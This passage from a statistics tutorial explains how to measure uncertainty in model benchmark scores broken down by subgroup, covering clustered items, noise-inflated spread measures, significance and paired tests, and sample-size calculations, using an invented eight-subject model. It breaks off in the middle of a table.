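These formulas all assume that the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Medical test sets may include several scans from one patient, and speech test sets may include many recordings of one speaker. Thirty related items like these give less information about a model's accuracy than thirty independent ones.

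Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which Anglin traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. For groups of m items each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between items in the same group, or the share of the total variance that lies between groups. At ρ = 0, the items are independent. At ρ = 1, the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong, so a group provides no more information than a single item.

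Suppose the 30 virology questions came in six groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the questions would give as much information as 30/2.2 ≈ 13.6 independent ones. The standard error would grow by a factor of √2.2, from 8.8 to about 13 points. With 13.6 items instead of 30, the Wilson interval would widen from 45.5–78.1% to 37.6–83.2%.

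Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which measures the correlation from the data:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. A pair adds to the total if the model gets both items right or both wrong, and reduces it if the model gets only one right. If the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the standard error grows.

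Miller computed the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger than the ordinary one. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly double, at 1.62 points instead of 0.86. By the design effect formula, these increases imply within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM.

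Whether a subgroup's score needs correcting for related questions depends on how those questions are divided among the subgroups. In MGSM, each language has only one version of each problem, so the score for a single language needs no correction, although the overall score does. In a reading test divided by topic, all the questions on a passage would fall into the same subgroup, so the score for each topic would still need correcting.

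### Small tests with grouped questions

Clustered standard errors work well with many groups of questions, but a small subgroup usually contains few. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with grouped questions and found that the clustered version of the textbook interval still fell short of 95% coverage when the tests were small. This interval also still has zero width when the score is perfect, because every term in the sum is then zero.

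Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model designed for grouped questions had the right coverage at all sizes. It gives each group its own accuracy, which varies around the evaluated model's overall accuracy, and estimates both the overall accuracy and the amount of variation from the data. Its interval therefore also reflects uncertainty about how much the groups differ. The test was severe because the simulated correlation averaged about 0.6, higher than in any of Miller's three benchmarks.

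Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but Anglin has since tested one. It takes the reduced number of items, reduces it further to allow for the small number of groups, and puts the result into the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a correlation of about 0.1 and a program that classified 90% of texts correctly. The ordinary Agresti-Coull interval contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time, compared with about 95% for the corrected intervals.

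With only six groups, the extra reduction is large. It would widen the virology interval from 37.6–83.2% to about 31–87%.

Adding groups narrows the confidence interval more than adding items to existing groups. Anglin gives the example of 400 texts with an accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.1 between texts by the same person. The interval would extend 4.3 points to either side if each person wrote 10 texts, and 9.3 points if each wrote 50.

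Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on strategic games, compared Wilson intervals with a bootstrap that redraws whole groups of trials. For the four individual models, the bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. For all the models together, they were 7.6 times as wide.

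Groups of related questions are easy to correct for when a benchmark labels them, but similar questions can also occur without labels. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used a program that measures similarity of meaning and found clusters of similar prompts in all 15 benchmarks or benchmark categories they examined. Clustering was strongest in MMLU's world history questions. In four sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave, they estimated that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These sets may be extreme, because their makers often write many variations on one known weakness, and questions with similar wording aren't always equally hard. Still, an author who finds near-duplicates in a subgroup of 30 questions should treat the Wilson interval as the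 narrowest plausible range.

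## Why do small subgroups make a model look more uneven than it is?

Suppose the invented model had a true accuracy of 80% in all eight subjects. Its scores would still differ, and the highest and lowest would tend to come from the subjects with the fewest questions. On 30 questions, such a model scores 70% or lower about 13% of the time and 90% or higher about 12% of the time. On 200 questions, each of these results occurs less than once in a thousand tests.

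If the model's true accuracy were the same in every subject of the invented test, astronomy or virology would still have the lowest score close to half the time with these question counts, although they are only two of the eight subjects. The same is true of the highest score.

Statisticians know this problem from other fields. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) is named after the formula for the standard error of an average, because people who don't know it have made serious mistakes for centuries. One of its examples is a map of kidney cancer death rates in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, and so are the counties with the highest rates. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the rate from one of the lowest in the country to one of the highest.

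In the costliest example, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and other American donors began paying in the late 1990s to replace large schools with small ones. Supporters pointed out that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague, Harris Zwerling, examined 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade test scores. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. If size didn't matter, chance would put one or two of the smallest schools in each group. Across all the schools, size made almost no difference to fifth-grade scores, and in eleventh grade the larger schools did better. By Wainer's account, the donors spent more than a billion dollars on a pattern that came from the small number of students in each school. The Gates Foundation moved away from the policy in 2005.

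### How large a gap can chance produce?

MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 57 subjects. If a test had the same number of subjects with 50 questions in each, and a model's true accuracy were 80% in all of them, the standard error of each subject's score would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points.

The expected gap between the best and worst score also grows with the number of subjects, since each one adds another chance of an extreme result. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 1.1 standard errors with two subjects, 2.8 with eight, 3.7 with twenty and 4.6 with 57. The imaginary model's scores would therefore span about 4.6 × 5.7 ≈ 26 points, from roughly 67% to 93%. A reader could easily mistake this spread for real strengths and weaknesses, even though the model is equally accurate in every subject.

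The table gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores when every subgroup's true accuracy is 80%.

| Subgroups | 50 items each | 200 items each | 800 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 8 | 16 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| 57 | 26 points | 13 points | 7 points |

Splitting a test into more subgroups makes a model look more uneven, both because there are more scores to compare and because each score is based on fewer questions. On a test of 1,600 questions, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores from chance alone is about 2 points with two subgroups and 8 points with eight.

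The eight invented subjects have unequal numbers of questions. If the model's true accuracy were 79.8% in all of them, the expected gap between its best and worst measured scores would still be about 13 points. The measured gap is 24 points, so the model may well be uneven, but the true gap is probably smaller.

### The worst score is partly bad luck

In the imaginary test with 57 subjects, the lowest score is about 67% on average, 13 points below the model's true accuracy in that subject. The subject came last by chance, so the model would average 80% on 50 new questions about it.

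When the subgroups' true accuracies differ, chance accounts for less of the measured differences, but it still tends to exaggerate them. On average, the lowest of several noisy scores is below the lowest true accuracy.

Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured the effect on real data in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. The language model Gemma 3 12B labelled online comments as toxic or harmless, and they scored it separately on comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as a religion or a race. They used the bootstrap to redraw the test comments thousands of times. With a typical prompt, the identity with the lowest score kept last place in only 47% of the redraws, and they estimated that noise lowered the minimum score by 1.3 points. On another test, MultiNLI, one of the ten genres of text was clearly the hardest and kept last place in 91% of the redraws, and the estimated error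 was only 0.1 points. The identity groups had about 400 comments each, so last place can be unstable even in fairly large subgroups if their accuracies are close together.

Researchers who try to help the worst-served group often judge their success by how far the lowest score rises, which can overstate or understate the improvement. Among 36 prompts that Marchenko and Somov compared with the original on the identity groups, the best raised the lowest score by 1.9 points. If none of the prompts were any better than the original, luck alone would typically give the best of them a gain of 2.7 points. On a test of toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, which had started with the lowest score, by 6.1 points. The lowest score rose by only 2.4 points because accuracy in German fell and became the new lowest. Reporting the gain in the group that started last, alongside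 the gain in the lowest score, makes such an improvement visible.

Authors can reduce the error by using separate data to choose a subgroup and to measure it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's answers, uses this method to measure how far accuracy falls on the worst-affected questions. It uses half of the runs to identify those questions and the other half to measure the fall, then averages the result over many random splits.

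The same method works for subgroups. An author can use half of each subject's questions to find the lowest-scoring subject, then report that subject's score on the other half. That score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen subject's accuracy, but another subject may have a lower true accuracy. On average, the split-half score is therefore at or above the lowest true accuracy, and the ordinary lowest score is at or below it, so the two give a rough bracket. The bracket would be very rough for virology, which would have only 15 questions in each half.

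### Measures of overall spread

Many papers and software tools summarize a subgroup breakdown with a spread measure, a single number for how much accuracy varies across subgroups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected five such measures from the fairness literature and software and added the variance. The last column gives each measure for the invented model, whose eight scores have a simple average of 79.2%.

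| Spread measure | How to calculate it | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest score minus lowest | 24.2 points |
| Max-min ratio | Highest score divided by lowest | 1.38 |
| Max absolute difference | Largest distance of any score from the average | 15.8 points |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance of the scores from their average | 5.8 points |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the average, divided by the number of subgroups minus 1 | 0.0060 (standard deviation 7.8 points) |
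| Generalized entropy index | Average of (score / average)^α − 1, divided by α(α − 1) | 0.0042 (for α = 2) |

Microsoft's Fairlearn software used the highest and lowest scores, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 and LinkedIn's LiFT used the entropy index, which comes from research on income inequality. Neither Fairlearn nor LiFT reported how uncertain its numbers were.

All six measures are too high on average, and the mean absolute deviation shows why most simply. If a subgroup's true accuracy equals the average, its true distance from the average is zero. But its observed score will almost always be a little above or below the average, and both count as a positive distance, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

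For the variance, Lum and colleagues worked out exactly how much the noise adds. Let K be the number of subgroups, Yₖ the score of subgroup k, μₖ its true accuracy and σₖ its standard error. The observed variance is

(Σ Yₖ² − K × Ȳ²) / (K − 1),

where Ȳ is the average score. Over many repeated tests, Yₖ² averages μₖ² + σₖ², so noise adds Σσₖ² to the first sum. Noise also raises Ȳ², but only by Σσₖ²/K², because errors in different subgroups partly cancel in the average. The noise left in the bracket is

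Σσₖ² − Σσₖ²/K = Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K,

and dividing by K − 1 gives

expected observed variance = true variance + Σσₖ²/K.

The last term is the average squared standard error of the scores. Readers want to know the true variance, also called the between-subgroup variance. In the imaginary test with 57 subjects, the true variance is zero, but noise alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

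The other measures don't have such a simple formula, so the researchers tested all six by simulation. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and gave the groups evenly spaced true accuracies of up to 90%. They simulated the test 1,000 times for each setting. Every measure overstated the true spread, and the error grew with the number of groups. If all groups have a true accuracy of 90%, the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.9 points with 5 groups and 5.2 points with 150.

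Sampling noise in small subgroups makes comparisons between breakdowns unreliable. A model that is equally uneven by age and by language will look more uneven by language if the data contain 15 age groups and 40 languages. The number of groups alone doesn't determine which breakdown is noisier, though, because a few groups of very unequal size can produce more noise than many equal ones.

### Subtracting the noise

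Since the formula gives the size of the error, an analyst can remove it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error.

The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 to combine results from different experiments. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which a variance cannot be, so Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing it with zero.

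For the invented model, subtracting the average squared standard error (0.00216) from the observed variance (0.00601) leaves 0.00385. This lowers the standard deviation across subjects from 7.8 to 6.2 points. Virology has 3% of the questions but contributes 45% of the noise.

The corrected standard deviation of 6.2 points is uncertain because it is based on only eight subjects. Its 95% interval, calculated with a common method for pooling results from separate studies (meta-analysis), runs from about zero to 14 points. Leaving out virology would lower the figure to 3.0 points, so about half of the estimated unevenness depends on that subject's 30 questions.

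The correction also removes too little noise if the standard errors are too small, as they are when a small subgroup has a perfect score or its questions come in related groups.

Lum and colleagues checked the estimator on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. Some simulations had 50 people in every group and others had 10 to 90 per group. The true accuracies were either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. In all four combinations, the corrected estimates centered on the true variance, while the uncorrected ones were too high.

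An interval for the corrected variance takes more care. The obvious method is to bootstrap the corrected variance and take the middle 95% of the results. This fails because the bootstrap adds noise of its own. The test has already scattered the observed scores around the true accuracies, and every redraw scatters them again around the observed scores. For a group of n people with true accuracy μ, the sampling variance of a redrawn score is

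2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

almost twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n. Subtracting the ordinary amount removes only one of the two layers. For the invented model, redrawn scores would have an average variance of about 0.0082. Subtracting 0.0022 gives 0.0060, which is the uncorrected value again.

The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers from each bootstrap result. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

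| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All 80% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | All 80% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | 10% to 90% | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the top two rows are the most worrying result, because they mean that an auditor using either of the simpler methods on a perfectly even model with 100 small groups would have found "significant" unevenness every time.

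The researchers then applied the method to real data, the Adult Income dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87.3% of the rest. They divided this test set into five racial groups and eight age groups. White people made up 86% of the test set, while the oldest age group made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

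One measure was the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified. For both race and age, the uncorrected intervals lay entirely above zero, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Only high earners count toward this rate, so the smallest groups contributed even fewer people than their size in the test set suggests.

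### Calibration gaps that came from sample size

The same error affects measures other than accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 70 of every 100 skin lesions it rates as 70% likely to be cancer turn out to be cancer. Doctors need calibrated probabilities to weigh a model's output against other evidence. A popular measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the absolute gap between stated and actual rates. Absolute gaps can't cancel, so chance puts the measure above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. For lesions that such a model rates at 70%, the average gap is about 11 points in a bin of 10 lesions and under 3 points in a bin of 200.

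A small subgroup can make a model look unfair to a minority, as Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*. They trained a model to detect skin cancer in clinical photographs from Brazil and repeated the experiment over 25 splits of the data. The photographs included about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned patients. The model separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

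That isn't conclusive, because a smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect. The researchers therefore compared the light-skinned patients with a smaller random sample of the same patients. Most calibration measures differed significantly, although only the number of patients had changed. The researchers also created a million artificial predictions whose calibration they controlled. When the predictions were perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error and two similar measures rose as the test set shrank. The effect faded when the calibration was made much worse, because real errors then outweighed the noise. Two other measures barely depended on sample size. They are based on how much recalibration improves the Brier score or cross-entropy, which grade each prediction individually.

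Ricci Lara and colleagues make a good case that the original gap was an artifact, but they had too few dark-skinned patients to show that the model was equally well calibrated for that group.

### Can a correction hide real harm?

A developer who wants favorable results could misuse all these methods. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that groups are equal, and in the census example it may only mean that the small groups had too few people to detect a difference. Lum and colleagues warn that small measured disparities don't guarantee a fair system.

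A corrected variance of exactly zero is especially weak evidence that a model is equally accurate across subjects, because negative estimates are set to zero. Suppose a test has eight subjects with 50 questions each, and the model's true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The true accuracies of its best and worst subjects then differ by about 11 points on average, but the corrected variance will be zero in roughly 30% of tests. If the model were equally accurate in all eight subjects, the corrected variance would be zero in about 57% of tests, only about twice as often.

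Medical researchers face the same problem when they pool trials and ask whether a treatment's effect varies between them. *The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery* notes that the usual test for such variation has low power when the studies are small or few. Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013), in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, suspected that many real differences go unnoticed for this reason. To estimate how many, they compared the share of 57,397 published meta-analyses that estimated zero variation between trials with the share in simulations where they knew the true variation.

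Some ways of handling small groups hide harm to them. Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the data, which keeps tiny groups from dominating the result. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could then be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

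Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the more basic choice is who bears the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that a model meets a required accuracy in every group unless the data show otherwise, and so looks at the upper end of each group's interval, the score plus 1.64 standard errors. Their "pessimist" presumes that the model falls short in some group until the data show that every group meets the requirement, and so looks at the lower end.

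For the invented model, the optimist would accept any required accuracy up to 77%, and the pessimist would accept none above 49%. Virology sets the pessimist's limit, and law sets the optimist's. Law has a higher score than virology, 72% against 63.3%, but it also has a much narrower interval because it has 200 questions. Virology has so few questions that the upper end of its interval is slightly above law's.

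The optimist's rule can therefore discourage people from collecting data, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments on widely used fairness datasets, the optimist's limit tended to rise as they added data, but they also trained the models on the larger samples, so the models were improving. A larger test doesn't improve a finished model. If the invented model scored the same 63.3% on 230 virology questions, the optimist's limit would fall from 77% to 69%, and the pessimist's would rise from 49% to 58%.

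## When does a significance test between two subgroups tell the reader something?

Spread measures summarize all the subgroups, but many claims in papers concern only two of them. The invented model scored 72% in law and 84% in biology, with 200 questions in each. To learn whether its true accuracy is lower in law, a reader has to compare the 12-point gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce.

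The questions in the two subjects are separate, like the grammar and vocabulary questions earlier, so the standard error of the gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

which gives √(0.72 × 0.28/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) = 4.1 points. The 95% interval for the gap is 12 ± 1.96 × 4.1, or about 4 to 20 points.

The significance test assumes that the model's true accuracy is the same on both subjects, so its standard error uses the model's accuracy on all 400 questions, 78%. This standard error is also about 4.1 points. The gap is 2.9 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.004.

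Bowyer and colleagues explain that a difference is significant at the 5% level exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero. The interval is more useful than the test because it also shows how large the gap might be. Here, a true gap of 5 points fits the data about as well as one of 19.

### Small counts

With few items, the bell curve behind both calculations is a poor approximation. Fisher's exact test replaces it with counting. The invented model got 11 of 30 virology questions wrong and 5 of 40 astronomy questions. If the 16 wrong answers had fallen at random among the 70 questions, virology would have received 11 or more of them 1.8% of the time. Results at least as unlikely in the other direction, with two or fewer in virology, bring the p-value to 0.023. The ordinary test gives 0.017. (Both are too small, because these subjects are the best and worst of eight, a problem for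 the next section.)

Fisher's test is cautious. According to Bowyer and colleagues, intervals derived from it always reach their stated coverage but tend to be too wide on small tests. Two alternatives work better:

- Newcombe's interval for a gap combines the two Wilson intervals. For law minus virology, a gap of 8.7 points, it runs from about −8 to +27 points, while the textbook formula gives −10 to +27.
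- The Bayesian method draws thousands of pairs of accuracies from the two subjects' Beta distributions and looks at the differences. It gives a probability of about 85% that the model's true accuracy is lower in virology than in law, if every accuracy was equally likely to begin with.

### Two common misreadings

Two subgroups' accuracies can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. The Wilson intervals for law (65.4% to 77.8%) and history (75.0% to 85.8%) overlap, but the 9-point gap between the subjects has an interval of 0.7 to 17.3 points and a p-value of 0.03. Readers often take overlap to mean that there is no significant difference. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this rule among common false interpretations.

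The rule fails because it allows for both scores being wrong by their full margin at once, in opposite directions, which rarely happens. Textbook intervals for law and history would stop overlapping only if the gap exceeded 1.96 × (3.2 + 2.8) ≈ 11.7 points, but the difference is significant once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(3.2² + 2.8²) ≈ 8.3 points. According to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the gap needed to separate the intervals is around 40% larger than the gap needed for significance when the results are independent.

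In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether two intervals overlap came closest to matching a test at the 5% level when the intervals were about 84%. Authors who expect readers to compare bars by eye could draw 84% intervals and label them clearly. If two textbook 95% intervals from separate sets of questions don't overlap, the difference is significant.

The other misreading comes from comparing two p-values. The table compares law with three other subjects.

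| Subject | Items | Lead over law | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 12.0 points | 4.0 to 20.0 | 0.004 |
| History | 200 | 9.0 points | 0.7 to 17.3 | 0.03 |
| Medicine | 100 | 9.0 points | −0.9 to 18.9 | 0.09 |

The model scored 81% in both history and medicine. This is significantly better than its law score for history but not for medicine, only because medicine has half as many questions. An author could truthfully report just these test results, but readers would take them to mean that the model is better at history than at medicine.

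Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, pointed out that even large changes in significance can come from small changes in the underlying quantities, so the problem goes beyond the arbitrary 5% line. In an example from a later blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a p-value of 0.2 corresponds to a result 1.3 standard errors from zero, and one of 0.005 to a result 2.8 standard errors from zero. If these came from two runs of the same experiment, the results would differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference. So chance alone can make one run look like strong evidence and the other like none.

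### When both subgroups have the same questions

Suppose evaluators translate the 200 law questions into Hindi, and the model gets 132 right instead of 144, a gap of 6 points. If the two sets contained different questions, the p-value would be 0.19 and the interval would run from −3 to +15 points. Because the questions are the same, an analyst can compare the model's results on each question in the two languages.

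Suppose the model got 124 questions right in both languages, 48 wrong in both, 20 right only in English and 8 right only in Hindi. McNemar's test uses only the last two groups, 28 questions in total, because questions with the same result in both languages don't show which language the model does better in. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, gives the same reason when it uses the test to compare two models. If language made no difference, each of the 28 questions would be equally likely to be right only in English or only in Hindi, and a split of 20 to 8 or worse, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.036.

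With b questions right only in English, c right only in Hindi and n questions in all, the standard error of the gap is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √(28 − 0.72) / 200 = 2.6 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Pairing nearly halves the width because questions that are hard in English tend to be hard in Hindi too. Miller expresses the gain through the correlation between the two sets of scores:

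SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation ).

In the invented translation the correlation is about 0.7. At a correlation of zero, pairing gains nothing.

A test cannot find a significant difference when very few questions change. If five questions change, all in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so at least six must change for a result to be significant at the 0.05 level. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two language models on a small set of questions in German and English. In some conditions, fewer than five questions changed between the models, and the paper sensibly gives no p-value for them. In one German condition, the interval for the gap extended about 25 points on either side of the estimate.

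A paired test on translations treats each translation as the same question, but often it is not quite the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated each question's difficulty for language models in each language. On average, 48.3% of the tested questions in MGSM and 31.8% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, even after correction for the overall difference between languages.

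The accuracy gap between two languages can also depend on who translated the test. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same items from Belebele, a reading test, translated by humans and by a language model. Average accuracy was 94.1% with the human translations and 97.7% with the machine ones, against 98.8% in English. The gap to English was therefore 4.7 points with the human translations and 1.1 points with the machine ones. A significance test on either gap would not show how much of it came from the translation rather than the language.

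*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones. The interval was 18.2 to 21.3 points, so the gap was not due to chance. But when reviewers checked 24 items per language, they found major defects in 2 of the English items and in up to 10 of the Chinese and Hindi ones, including fractions that had turned into dates. The paper treats the 19.8 points as an upper limit on the effect of question language.

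### Does one model's lead depend on the subgroup?

Papers often claim that a new model beats an older one in some subgroups but not in others. Suppose a competing model answers the same questions as the hypothetical model.

| | Invented model | Rival | Lead | p-value (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 72% | 64% | 8 points | 0.02 |
| Biology | 84% | 80% | 4 points | 0.22 |

The invented model is right where the rival is wrong on 30 law questions and 20 biology questions, and the rival is right where the model is wrong on 14 and 12. Concluding that "our model beats the rival in law but not in biology" repeats the Gelman and Stern error. The claim is that the lead differs between subjects, so the analyst has to test that difference. The leads have standard errors of 3.3 and 2.8 points, and their difference, 4 points, has a standard error of √(3.3² + 2.8²) = 4.3. The 95% interval runs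 from about −4 to +12 points and the p-value is 0.35. These data give no good reason to think that the lead depends on the subject.

An interaction test checks whether one model's lead over another differs between subgroups. If the lead on a whole benchmark has standard error s, the lead in each half has standard error √2 × s, and the difference between the two leads has standard error 2s. Detecting a difference as large as the overall lead therefore takes four times as many questions as detecting the lead itself.

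Significant results in every subgroup don't settle whether the subgroups differ, either. *ATHOS* (2026) presents a method for testing overlapping subgroups in medical trials and applies it to data on HIV drugs. For one combination of drugs, the method confirmed a benefit in 73 subgroups. But after correction for the number of tests, the benefit did not differ significantly by any of the eleven patient characteristics examined, in any of the drug comparisons.

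### Harder questions or a weaker model?

The p-value of 0.004 can't show whether the model has learned less law than biology or the law questions are harder, and a larger test would only make the p-value smaller.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a reference, such as the scores of other models or people on the same test. The rival's accuracy dropped 16 points from biology to law, while the invented model's dropped 12. This suggests that the law questions are hard for models generally and that the invented model has no special weakness there. The difference between the two drops equals the change in the lead from biology to law, so the calculation is the same.

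The references used for comparison also have faults. Two models trained on similar text may share a weakness in law, and comparing them would hide it. People who take a medical exam have usually studied medicine, so their scores understate how hard the exam would be for anyone else.

Equal accuracy may not be the right expectation for groups of people. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally be more accurate for some groups than others, because the groups' data differ. An analyst can partly allow for this by comparing similar cases. For example, researchers at a company that automates insurance decisions compared patient groups' error rates within the same medical guideline, because some guidelines are harder to apply than others. This adjusts only for differences that the analyst knows about and has recorded.

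### How many questions does a test need?

The power of a test depends on the size of the true gap and on its standard error, s. The test finds a gap significant when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 × s. Measured gaps scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be at least

1.96 × s + 0.84 × s = 2.8 × s.

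This is the minimum detectable difference. With n questions in each subgroup, s is √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ), and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap².

For true accuracies of 80% and 70%, this comes to 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290 questions in each subgroup, more than any of the eight invented subjects has.

| True accuracies | Gap | Questions per subgroup |
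|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 5 points | about 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | 2 points | about 6,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Pairing, in which both models answer the same questions, reduces the number. In an example from Miller, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 970 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap. The example assumes graders score each answer by the model's probability of being right, which varies less than a right-or-wrong score.

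An author whose test already exists can calculate the minimum difference it can detect with the questions it has. When one subject of the invented test is compared with the other seven together, the standard error is 7.4 points for virology and 3.2 for law, so the minimum detectable differences are about 21 and 9 points. Virology's score is 17 points below that of the other subjects, which is less than its minimum, while law's is 9.8 points below, which is slightly more than its minimum.

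Virology's gap is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04 by Fisher's test, even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference, because any measured gap above 1.96 × 7.4 ≈ 15 points is significant. But low power makes such a result less trustworthy. If virology's true gap were 8 points, only about one test in five would be significant, and the measured gaps in those tests would average about 19 points. A small subgroup can reach significance only when its measured gap is large, so a significant result greatly exaggerates a modest true gap.

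Some subgroups are too small for certain differences to reach significance, whatever the model scores. If a model's accuracy elsewhere is 84%, a perfect score is not significantly better until the subgroup has 22 questions, because the chance of getting 21 out of 21 right at that accuracy, 0.84²¹, is above 0.025. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) sets such limits for a different measure, the share of people who receive an unfavorable decision, and calls the sizes at which no disparity could reach significance the "no-power" zone.

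*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula for auditors planning to collect data. One of its two additions is a tolerance, a gap that the auditor is prepared to accept. The auditor then tests whether the true gap exceeds the tolerance, and the formula divides by the square of the excess. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting a true gap of 10 takes about 1,160 questions per subgroup instead of 290.

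The best way to divide the data between two subgroups is in proportion to the standard deviations of their item scores. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, the best split is 47% to 53%, which saves only about three questions out of 580 compared with equal halves. Real datasets are often much further from the best split than equal halves are, as when one group makes up 7% of the data.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that predicts high incomes from US census data, comparing white with Black or African American people. An audit would need 855 people in all to detect the 9-point gap in how often the model predicted a high income. It would need 1,379 to detect a larger gap of 11 points in the true positive rate, because only people who actually have high incomes count toward that rate. It would need 846,671 to detect a 0.3-point gap in another measure. These numbers are rough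 because they depend on guesses about accuracies that the audit has yet to measure.

### Significance and detectable gaps in a simulated audit

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, examined how the size of a gap can fail to match its statistical significance when subgroups differ in size. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and trained models to predict who had the disease. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, race, age and access to food. For each characteristic, they measured the largest gap between any two groups in the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever was greater, and tested its significance in every disease.

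Characteristics with larger gaps tended to have significant gaps in more diseases, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean identical orderings). When the researchers divided each gap by the characteristic's own minimum detectable difference, the correlation rose to 0.78.

| Characteristic | Largest gap | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Minimum detectable difference | Diseases in which the gap was significant |
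|---|---|---|---|---|
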